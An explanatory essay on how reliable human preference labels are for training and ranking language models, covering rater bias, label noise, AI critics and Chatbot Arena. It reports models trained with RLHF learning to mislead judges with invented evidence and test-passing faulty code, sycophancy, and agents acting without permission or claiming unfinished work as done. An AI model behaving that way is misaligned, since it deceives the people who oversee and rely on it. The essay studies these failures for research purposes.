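The case for preserving differences is strongest when users can get different answers. Length was the most common source of disagreement in both samples studied by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, and a chatbot can give short answers to people who want them. There is less reason to adapt to individual preferences when an answer could harm someone other than the user.

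Preserving the differences does not settle which answer to choose when everyone must get the same one. A Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences calls legitimate differences a "signal to be respected", but leaves open whether a system should follow the majority or protect whoever is worst off. In the example with three answers, a majority prefers A to each of the other two, the Borda count selects B, and C is best for the person who benefits least.

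A developer who keeps individual answers can try all of these rules or apply a rubric later, but individual preferences can't be recovered from majority labels. Storing the answers costs almost nothing, but collecting enough of them is expensive, because asking ten people per prompt instead of one means the same number of judgments covers a tenth as many prompts. A project could collect many opinions on only some of its prompts, as Community Alignment did.

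## Judgments that are consistent but wrong

A confident false answer can fool most of the people who judge it. Suppose raters compare one with a correct but plainly written answer, and each rater has a 70% chance of picking the false one. The question has a right answer, so this is not a difference in values. If the raters decide independently, adding more of them makes the wrong result more certain:

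| Number of raters | Chance that the majority picks the false answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 25 | 98% |
| 101 | over 99.9% |

A majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more popular, right or wrong.

### Why agreement can't expose a shared error

The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem. If 70% of votes favor a false answer over the correct one, the false answer's estimated latent score is 0.85 higher. After ten votes, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so the correct answer could still have the higher score. After 1,000 votes, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.0, which rules that out.

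Methods that estimate each rater's reliability penalize a rater who avoids an error the others share. Suppose ten raters label 100 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Twenty answers contain a fluently written false claim that nine of the raters accept, while the tenth looks it up and rejects it. All ten label the other 80 answers correctly. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate an error rate of about 0% for the nine and 20% for the tenth, when the true rates are the reverse. Removing the tenth rater would raise agreement to 100% and leave the labels on those 20 answers wrong.

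Active selection may even stop choosing these 20 answers for rating because their labels look settled. Check questions with known answers can expose the problem, but only if the known answers come from outside the group. If the company takes them from the raters' majority, or from a reward model trained on the majority's labels, the tenth rater will fail the check.

### Length, confidence and flattery

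Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested crowdworkers' judgments against their own careful labels. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, had crowdworkers mark errors in the answers, and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

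Carelessness probably doesn't explain this. In a related experiment with similar crowdworkers, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it below its neighbour more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But noticing an off-topic answer takes much less work than checking an answer's facts. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they labelled the answers, which makes their labels an imperfect standard.

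An answer's assertiveness also correlated with its overall quality score, at 0.68. That alone doesn't prove a bias, because a confident tone may be warranted in a good answer. Raters in this study also preferred longer answers until repetition set in, but that doesn't prove a bias either, because some of the extra text was presumably useful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites a clearer case, in which a language model wrote longer answers of lower quality after being trained with a reward model based on people's upvotes.

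A developer can add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model and subtract its effect from the scores. For example, if 200 extra words add 0.4 to an answer's score, that answer would get about 60% of the votes against an otherwise equal one, and the correction would restore an even split. But the votes can't show how much of that 0.4 is bias and how much is credit for useful content, so the correction may penalize thorough answers.

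Flattery matters most when the user is mistaken. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, analysed Anthropic's preference data. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training against the resulting preference models sometimes led models to agree with the user instead of being truthful.

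Even a weak preference for flattery can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a flattering false answer over a correct one 55% of the time. Ideal DPO training with β at 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the flattering answer by (0.55 / 0.45)^10, or about 7.4, by the formula given earlier. A model that gave the flattering answer 20% of the time before training would give it 65% of the time afterward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

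Newer models still have the problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites 2025 studies in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time and endorsed either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they were given. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. In a test set about marketplaces, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading.

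These 2025 findings describe model behavior. They don't measure how often human raters prefer a false or flattering answer, which a project would need to know to correct its labels.

### Raters and the models trained on their approval

Wen and colleagues measured human error directly, before and after training models with RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People had up to three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. The researchers checked these judgments against answers from people who had read the stories without a time limit, and against a full set of tests for the programs.

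Training barely improved correctness, but it raised approval and made the judges worse at their job:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The 58.5% error rate is worse than flipping a coin. If every question had that error rate, the majority of 25 independent judges would be wrong about 80% of the time.

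The judges had practised on warm-up examples and earned more for correct decisions. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests judges tended to try.

This became one of the best-known results on the subject, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and found serious flaws in how the models were trained (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model in training saw only the start of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. Since it couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could earn reward mainly by learning to sound correct.

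Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories and a newer language model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell also depended on the older model or its way of answering.

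Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether people would judge the corrected model's answers more accurately. The original judges did accept those false arguments, but it's now unclear how often ordinary training produces them. Chandna and colleagues still consider the general risk plausible, and say that production systems have learned to mislead people, though through feedback from users rather than paid raters.

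The flawed setup does show what happens when nobody checks the facts. When raters skip the source material, the reward model gets much the same information as a model that never received that material.

### When experts can't check the answer

Even experts have no answer key for some questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, spending about six minutes on it. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

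The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This avoids counting agreement that the discussion produced.

| Judgments included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with "strong" confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. The reported gain of 15 percentage points, from 53% to 68%, comes from combining discussion with keeping only confident judgments. Among confident judgments, agreement rose by 9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points because each stage had only 65 to 76 comparisons.

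The final benchmark includes only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. It contains 92 pairs. Other researchers matched its labels an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

Baig and colleagues call the 77% an estimate of expert accuracy, but the labels are the preferences of individual researchers. If everyone's errors were independent and equally frequent, 77% agreement would mean that each person is wrong about 13% of the time. If they share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work, they could be wrong much more often. Measuring how often they are wrong would require carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results.

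Judging by the recorded discussions, more care could fix some of the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. At least one person in each of those disputes may be wrong, but discussion can't establish who. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which need not involve any error.

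### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer is hard to compare with another because the rater has to remember what each one said. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does some of this work:

1. A language model splits each sentence into short claims that carry one piece of information each, using the original words where possible.
2. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
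3. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, each labelled with a keyword. The full text remains available beside the lists.

In the main test, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with this interface, DxHF, and five with an ordinary one. They picked the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary interface, but took 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

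The "correct" answers were the choices of earlier raters in Anthropic's preference data. The study therefore shows that people agreed more with those raters, but not that they were right more often. Yeh, Wang and colleagues re-examined part of this dataset in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025) and found clear mistakes. For example, one user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The original rater preferred an answer that talked only about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Other raters had to choose between two harmful or two false answers because the form had no option for rejecting both.

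Such mistakes matter a great deal in a test with only ten pairs. Suppose DxHF moved people 25 percentage points towards the recorded choice on one pair, and that choice was wrong. Correcting the label would lower the average gain by 5 points, enough to erase it.

Splitting an answer into short claims might still reduce some errors that raters share, because it removes much of the answer's tone and so may make a confident style less influential. But the researchers excluded questions that required specialist knowledge, and they didn't test whether raters caught more falsehoods.

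The method can also introduce errors. If the software fades an important claim, every rater is more likely to miss it. One participant warned that raters may lose the overall sense of an answer, and Shi and colleagues say the interface doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. A longer answer also produces a longer list of claims, which may look like more evidence. The formula for the study's simulated raters has this flaw as printed, because it adds up the claims' scores, although the text describes an average.

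### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall question with a list of criteria, so a rater who likes an answer's style still has to consider its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters gave a single quality score, refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much less effect.

Their results also show the limits of a checklist. Raters missed errors in assertive answers even though they were answering a separate question about factual accuracy. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different prompt, raters also marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Apparently, a bad first impression affected their ratings on the other criteria.

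People who had just used a checklist to look for specific errors also gave overall scores that tracked nearly all of those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. This improves the scores if the list is complete, but it also makes any omission matter more.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts an extreme case. Researchers at UCLA wrote rules for classifying television violence and focused on getting high agreement between raters. They got it, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

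A rubric for factual accuracy would probably work better if raters had to give evidence rather than an impression. For example, they could copy out the most doubtful claim and the passage in a source that supports or contradicts it. A reviewer could then see which raters had checked the claim and whether their sources were reliable.

### Choosing and training raters

Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with feedback, short tasks to limit fatigue, and a small pilot to check whether disagreements come from unclear instructions. For subjective questions, they advise against trying to define every term and suggest recruiting raters who resemble the eventual users.

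They applied this advice when choosing between two filters for a company chatbot. Both filters were meant to block questions that could lead to inappropriate or biased answers, but their decisions agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.09 on 7,795 questions). The researchers took 50 questions that the stricter filter had blocked and the other had let through. After a training example and a practice question, 80 people judged whether answering each question required a personal opinion or a value judgment. For most of the questions, the judgments leaned towards yes, so the researchers chose the stricter filter.

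This study can't show that selection and training make raters more accurate, because it had no correct answers to check against and no untrained group for comparison. Agreement was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Even full agreement would not have given the company the information it needed. The raters judged whether a question calls for an opinion, and someone can think it does and still want the chatbot to answer it.

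Fact-checking is a better test because experts have already investigated the claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a series of studies of crowdsourced fact-checking, found that ordinary workers' judgments of truthfulness often matched those of professional fact-checkers, and that combining several workers' judgments improved them. Workers who came back for later rounds spent more time and did better. They may have learned from experience, or more careful workers may have been more likely to return, so a company can't assume training newcomers would have the same effect.

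The way annotators are selected can also lead them to make the same errors. Workers' political leanings affected their judgments in these studies, so a panel of people with similar views may agree closely and be wrong about the same claims. Applicants who pass a test based on expert answers are likewise likely to share the experts' blind spots.

### More time and better sources

The judges in Wen and colleagues' story task had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. To read all of it, they would have needed to read more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times a normal speed. So they had to rely partly on the model's argument, which they were supposed to check. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit, and several of them judged each question.

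More time would presumably have helped, but the study didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how much. The returning workers in *In Crowd Veritas* took longer and judged better, but they also differed from newcomers in other ways. A project could measure the effect of time by randomly giving raters either three or fifteen minutes on questions with verified answers.

Access to sources isn't enough if raters don't use them well. Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but the raters still missed errors that the researchers found. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and had seven kinds of error to look for in each, so they had little reason to spend ten minutes tracing a claim. Sources can also lead raters to the same error. If the first search result repeats a popular myth, careful raters may all copy it, and their agreement will look like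 independent confirmation.

### Help from an AI critic

An AI critic reads an answer before or alongside the rater and points out possible mistakes. It can check more claims than a person has time for, and the rater only has to verify the problems it lists. *In Crowd Veritas* found that machine-written explanations made people more sceptical and better at detecting misinformation. But a rater who rejected every statement would also catch every falsehood, so an evaluation of a critic should also report how often raters reject true statements.

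The main danger is that raters defer to the critic. Language models help people verify facts "except when they are convincingly wrong", according to the title of a 2023 study by Si, Goyal and colleagues that Hosking and colleagues cite.

Deference can make individual raters more accurate and a panel less accurate. Suppose each rater working alone is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the critic is right 90% of the time. The table compares raters who ignore the critic, raters who follow it on a random half of questions, and raters who always follow it:

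| | Two raters agree | One rater is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the critic | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Follow it half the time | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Always follow it | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Agreement rises in every row while the panel's accuracy falls, because raters who follow the same critic tend to make the same errors. The critic still helps a project that collects one judgment per pair, raising accuracy from 80% to as much as 90%. A project that can afford five raters per pair would do better without the critic, unless the raters can tell when it is wrong.

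The critic may also have the same weaknesses as the model it checks. If both learned from raters who trusted confident prose, the critic may approve the same answers that fool people.

To limit deference, a project can record the rater's judgment before showing the critique and then allow a revision, much as in *TASTE*, where researchers scored the proposals before discussing them. On questions with verified answers, comparing the two judgments shows how often the critique led raters to correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Adding a few deliberately false critiques to the same questions would show which raters still check for themselves.

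## What better annotations do for trained and evaluated models

Developers pay for better annotations to get a better model or a fairer comparison between models. The benefit depends on which errors the better annotations remove. Some errors barely matter once there is enough data, but a model will learn others no matter how much data it is trained on.

### Why wrong labels can be harmless

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. A software fault then flips a random share *e* of the recorded choices. A's recorded win rate becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × 0.73:

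| Labels flipped | A's recorded win rate | Estimated gap | Labels needed to order a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 | 25 times as many |

Random flips at any rate below 50% shrink A's lead but don't reverse it, so a developer can make up for them with more labels. The last column is 1 / (1 − 2*e*)². By the same formula, one label from a rater who errs 5% of the time is worth 2.25 labels from a rater who errs 20% of the time. If the careful rater costs three times as much per label, the careless rater is better value.

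Errors that depend on an answer's content can do more harm than random errors at the same rate. Suppose raters pick the correct answer 80% of the time when it is the longer of the two, but only 40% of the time when it is the shorter. If both cases are equally common, 40% of the labels are wrong. If those errors were random, every correct answer would still be preferred 60% of the time. Here, shorter correct answers lose to longer wrong ones, and collecting more data doesn't change that. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives correctness a weight of 0.49 and length a weight of 0.90.

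### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can test this by flipping some labels in a preference dataset, training on the result and measuring how much performance drops. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early study of this kind, found much the same pattern as the table. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when they were completely random.

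Moderate random noise also did limited damage in later experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random noise, and to 53.2% when every label was random. The labels recorded more than which of two answers was better, and shifting them systematically left accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. DPO seems more fragile. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), a DPO-trained model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, which erased more than half of its lead over guessing.

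In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on Anthropic's preference data with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. The models then picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the unswapped labels judged their picks.

Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at a swap rate of 16% in one model and 33% in the other. Wu treats this shrinkage as damage that the usual accuracy check misses. Some of it is the harmless shrinkage in the table, since randomly flipping 25% of labels halves any small gap.

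The loss in the final selection is more worrying. The benefit of picking the best answer shrank as the swap rate rose and vanished at 50%, yet the corrupted reward models still gave their own picks ever higher scores. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. The scores also became more correlated with length as the labels got worse, with the correlation rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

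The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but a rater who can't tell two answers apart still labels about half of such pairs correctly, whereas Wu reversed every label. The experiment is therefore closer to raters sharing a mistaken view of fine distinctions than to raters being unsure.

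*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) artificially flipped preference labels, with a probability that depended on the content of each pair. Ordinary DPO lost accuracy and win rate quickly as flips increased. A version that also learned to predict which labels had been flipped, using features such as length, lost less. Because the flips were artificial, the pattern this version had to learn was known to exist.

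*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on the same data. At that rate, annotators would be wrong about 25% of the time if both groups erred independently and equally often, or 37% of the time if the researchers were always right. The 39% estimate is therefore at the high end, and some of it probably reflects differences in taste.

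Correcting such labels can help. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every human label that contradicted a trained model's prediction, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a summarization dataset. On both datasets, DPO with the flipped labels improved the language model's win rate over its starting version more than DPO with the original labels did.

### More labels or better ones?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran the largest published test of quality against quantity. They gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and used a small amount of human work to clean them:

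1. People labelled a small "gold" set. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have code executed to check it. They could consult AI models, but not leave the decision to them.
2. A group of language models labelled a much larger "silver" set. For each pair, they saw similar pairs with the human labels as examples.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched the pool for pairs like those it had got wrong, taking up to eight for each mistake, and had these labelled next.
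4. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process ran without people. The reward model kept the existing labels it agreed with and sent the rest to the language models. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, served as another filter.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

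The researchers tested the effects of quality and quantity separately, using an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't improve on the model trained on the small starting set. Adding cleaned pairs improved it steadily, and about 290,000 of them, 1.8% of the total, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The rejected pairs were also useful once the researchers swapped the winner and the loser. In the final version, adding such pairs raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6.

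A further test in the first round asked what the human annotators needed:

| Information given to annotators | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No human labels added | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full checking rules | 74.2 |

Each setup used a different sample of pairs, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure exceeds that variation, but the 0.4-point gain from plain human judgment could come from sampling alone. Cleaning by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. People seem to have helped here mainly by checking.

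"Better" in this study means that a reward model more often identifies the better answer in a benchmark. This measure is less reliable than it sounds. Liu, Zeng and colleagues show that models that improved from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably improve on the other tests. HelpSteer2-Preference also used RewardBench to evaluate its filtering.

### One reward model as the checker

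*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public preference datasets by training the same language models on each with DPO and testing them on 14 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. One model's average score rose from 50.1 to 54.0 with the best dataset, but only to 50.2 with the worst.

They then scored every answer with a single reward model, FsfairX. In four of the datasets, the answer labelled as the winner scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They describe such mismatches as common and harmful. They used the mismatches, along with ratings of each prompt's quality and type, to assemble a new mixture, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

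We can't infer the labels' error rate from their 75% agreement with FsfairX. The labels could be perfect and FsfairX wrong on a quarter of pairs, or each could be wrong on about 15%, independently of the other. A brief check with another reward model gave similar results, but two reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. UltraMix's results are better evidence because the benchmarks don't depend on FsfairX. However, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing wrong labels, since the filter also removed poor prompts and changed the balance of tasks.

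### When AI labels beat human ones

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained very small language models, with 125 or 500 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The small model then labelled the other 70%, and a larger model trained on its labels. Each pair counted in proportion to the small model's confidence:

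weight = 2 × (*p* − 0.5),

where *p* is the probability it gave to the answer it preferred. A coin-flip counts for nothing, a 75% prediction for 0.5, and a 95% prediction for 0.9.

On average, this method beat DPO training on all of the human labels, by 68.8% to 66.4% for one family of models and by 70.6% to 65.1% for another, though it did worse in one of the eight comparisons. Yet the small annotators agreed with human labels they hadn't seen only 63–69% of the time.

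This can happen because a model that learns from thousands of labels averages out some of their random errors, so its labels can be more consistent than the ones it learned from. The weighting also favours pairs with a clear difference in quality, and such pairs trained DPO models best in ActiveUltraFeedback. Neither effect removes errors that the labels share. If the human labels favour long answers, the small model may be most confident about the pairs affected by that bias.

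The percentages are the share of prompts on which a reward model, rather than a person, scored the trained model's answer above its starting version's. For two of the three datasets, that reward model was from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The starting versions also differed, because each had first learned to imitate the answers chosen by its own annotator, human or AI. A weaker starting version would make the later improvement look larger. Each result also comes from a single training run. The study makes a good case for using human labels more efficiently, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting models.

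Finding that out requires asking people to judge the finished model. LMArena, the organization behind the best-known public arena, did so in an experiment with nine reward models. Each reward model picked answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of picks. The arena's users then compared the copies, casting 12,190 votes. Since everything else was the same, any difference in the final scores came from the reward models.

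### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

In an arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The largest arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* first used Elo updates, in which the final scores depend partly on the order of the matches. In 2023, LMSYS announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to all the votes together, because it gave steadier scores and precise confidence intervals. LMSYS still reports the scores on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

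The top-ranked models have similar scores. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All of the top ten scored at least 1492, so the leader was ahead of each by at most 15 points, and a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of matches.

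**Uncertainty.** The formula for the information in one comparison gives the number of votes needed to make such distinctions. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, a score has a margin of error of about 22 points, which is larger than the gap between first and tenth place. Arena therefore prints each model's best and worst possible ranks beside its rank. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In September, Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512 and Opus 4.6's from 1501 to 1509, so either could have been first.

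This rule is cautious. Two models scoring 1500 ± 5 and 1508 ± 5 have overlapping intervals, but the margin of error for the difference between their scores is only about 7 points, so the 8-point lead is probably real.

Ties are ambiguous, as described earlier, and Arena notes that treating every vote as a win or a loss would lose information. In the factual-accuracy ranking described below, Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

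**Writing style** can win votes by itself. In 2024, LMSYS added four features of each answer to its ranking model: length and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. The fitted model estimates how much each feature affects votes, and the adjusted ranking shows how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Like the length correction described earlier, this adjustment can remove credit for formatting that made an answer easier to use.

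### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the arena. It drew on 2 million matches among 243 models, according to a summary by Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. The researchers began the inquiry after noticing that one of their open models seemed to appear in fewer matches than proprietary ones, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

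The critics' main complaint was that some companies could privately test many unreleased variants of a model, see how each scored and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The critics also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, and found that training on such data could raise a model's result on a test called ArenaHard by up to 112%. They argued that removing models from the arena also made the ranking less reliable.

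Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It said the claim that private testing adds more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflates the best score by about 11 points, an effect that fades as new votes come in. It also pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI judge, so the 112% is not direct evidence about human votes.

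The 11 points are plausible, since a rough calculation suggests that the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. If the arena collected 27,000 new votes and pooled them with the first 3,000, only a tenth of that error would remain.

But this addresses only luck. When the variants really differ, private testing lets a company find the one that voters like best, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit because any lasting gain must come from a better model, which is true if voters reward the right things. Surge AI argues that they often don't. It says Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the arena, and that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI's staff disagreed with 52% of 500 votes they reviewed. Coin flips would produce about 50% disagreement on two-way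 choices, so if the staff were right, those votes were about as accurate as chance. However, Surge AI sells expert annotation and has an interest in the result.

One of Arena's own later findings supports the critics on data access. Arena reports that training an image model on 5 million of its votes, together with written criteria, lifted the model to second place in its text-to-image ranking. The votes clearly help a company do well in the arena, but the two sides disagree about whether they also help elsewhere.

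### How the largest arena works now

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several variants privately and withdraw them. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, and publishes a list of retired models. Once a public model enters testing, its maker can't stop the process and must keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena also still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models.

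It chooses public models with roughly equal probability, with some adjustments, and reweights the votes to correct for unequal numbers of matches. According to the policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however the operators choose the matches. That is true if the Bradley–Terry model fits. If some models do unusually well against particular opponents, the weights also affect the scores by determining which opponents count most.

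IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued the arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and that it sells detailed evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. The ranking code and part of the data are public, so outsiders can check how the rankings are calculated, but not the votes that remain private.

Several changes in 2026 deal with the limits of the votes themselves. In July, Arena added an optional ranking that takes account of factual accuracy. AI agents extract checkable claims from a sample of answers and search the web to estimate how likely each is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins that comparison. The software then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result, by minimizing

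(1 − *w*) × loss on votes + *w* × loss on factual comparisons,

with *w* set to 25% by default. An answer that makes no checkable claims can't lose to one whose claims are false.

Across models, the two measures had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls them "largely orthogonal". In the text arena, 87% of claims were true and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would include a false one. The AI checkers also make mistakes, but these results are still strong evidence that the 82 million votes don't measure accuracy. The votes are also all comparisons, and in the earlier test by Bansal and colleagues, the reward model trained on comparisons looked much better when it was evaluated with comparisons.

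Also in July, Arena began ranking new models before people had voted on them, using a reward model trained on millions of past votes. For models released after its training data ended, the reward model's ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were over 10 points apart, it picked the better one more than 90% of the time. This makes evaluation faster, but the reward model also learns the voters' preferences, including their mistakes.

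The operators now rely even less on user judgments to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. The Alignment Index, launched in October, measures how often agents act without permission, attribute statements or choices to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. It originally relied on users to object. Since November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, AI judges from several companies have read each sampled session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if a majority of them agree. The measured failure rates generally rose because the judges caught unauthorized actions and unfinished work that users had missed.
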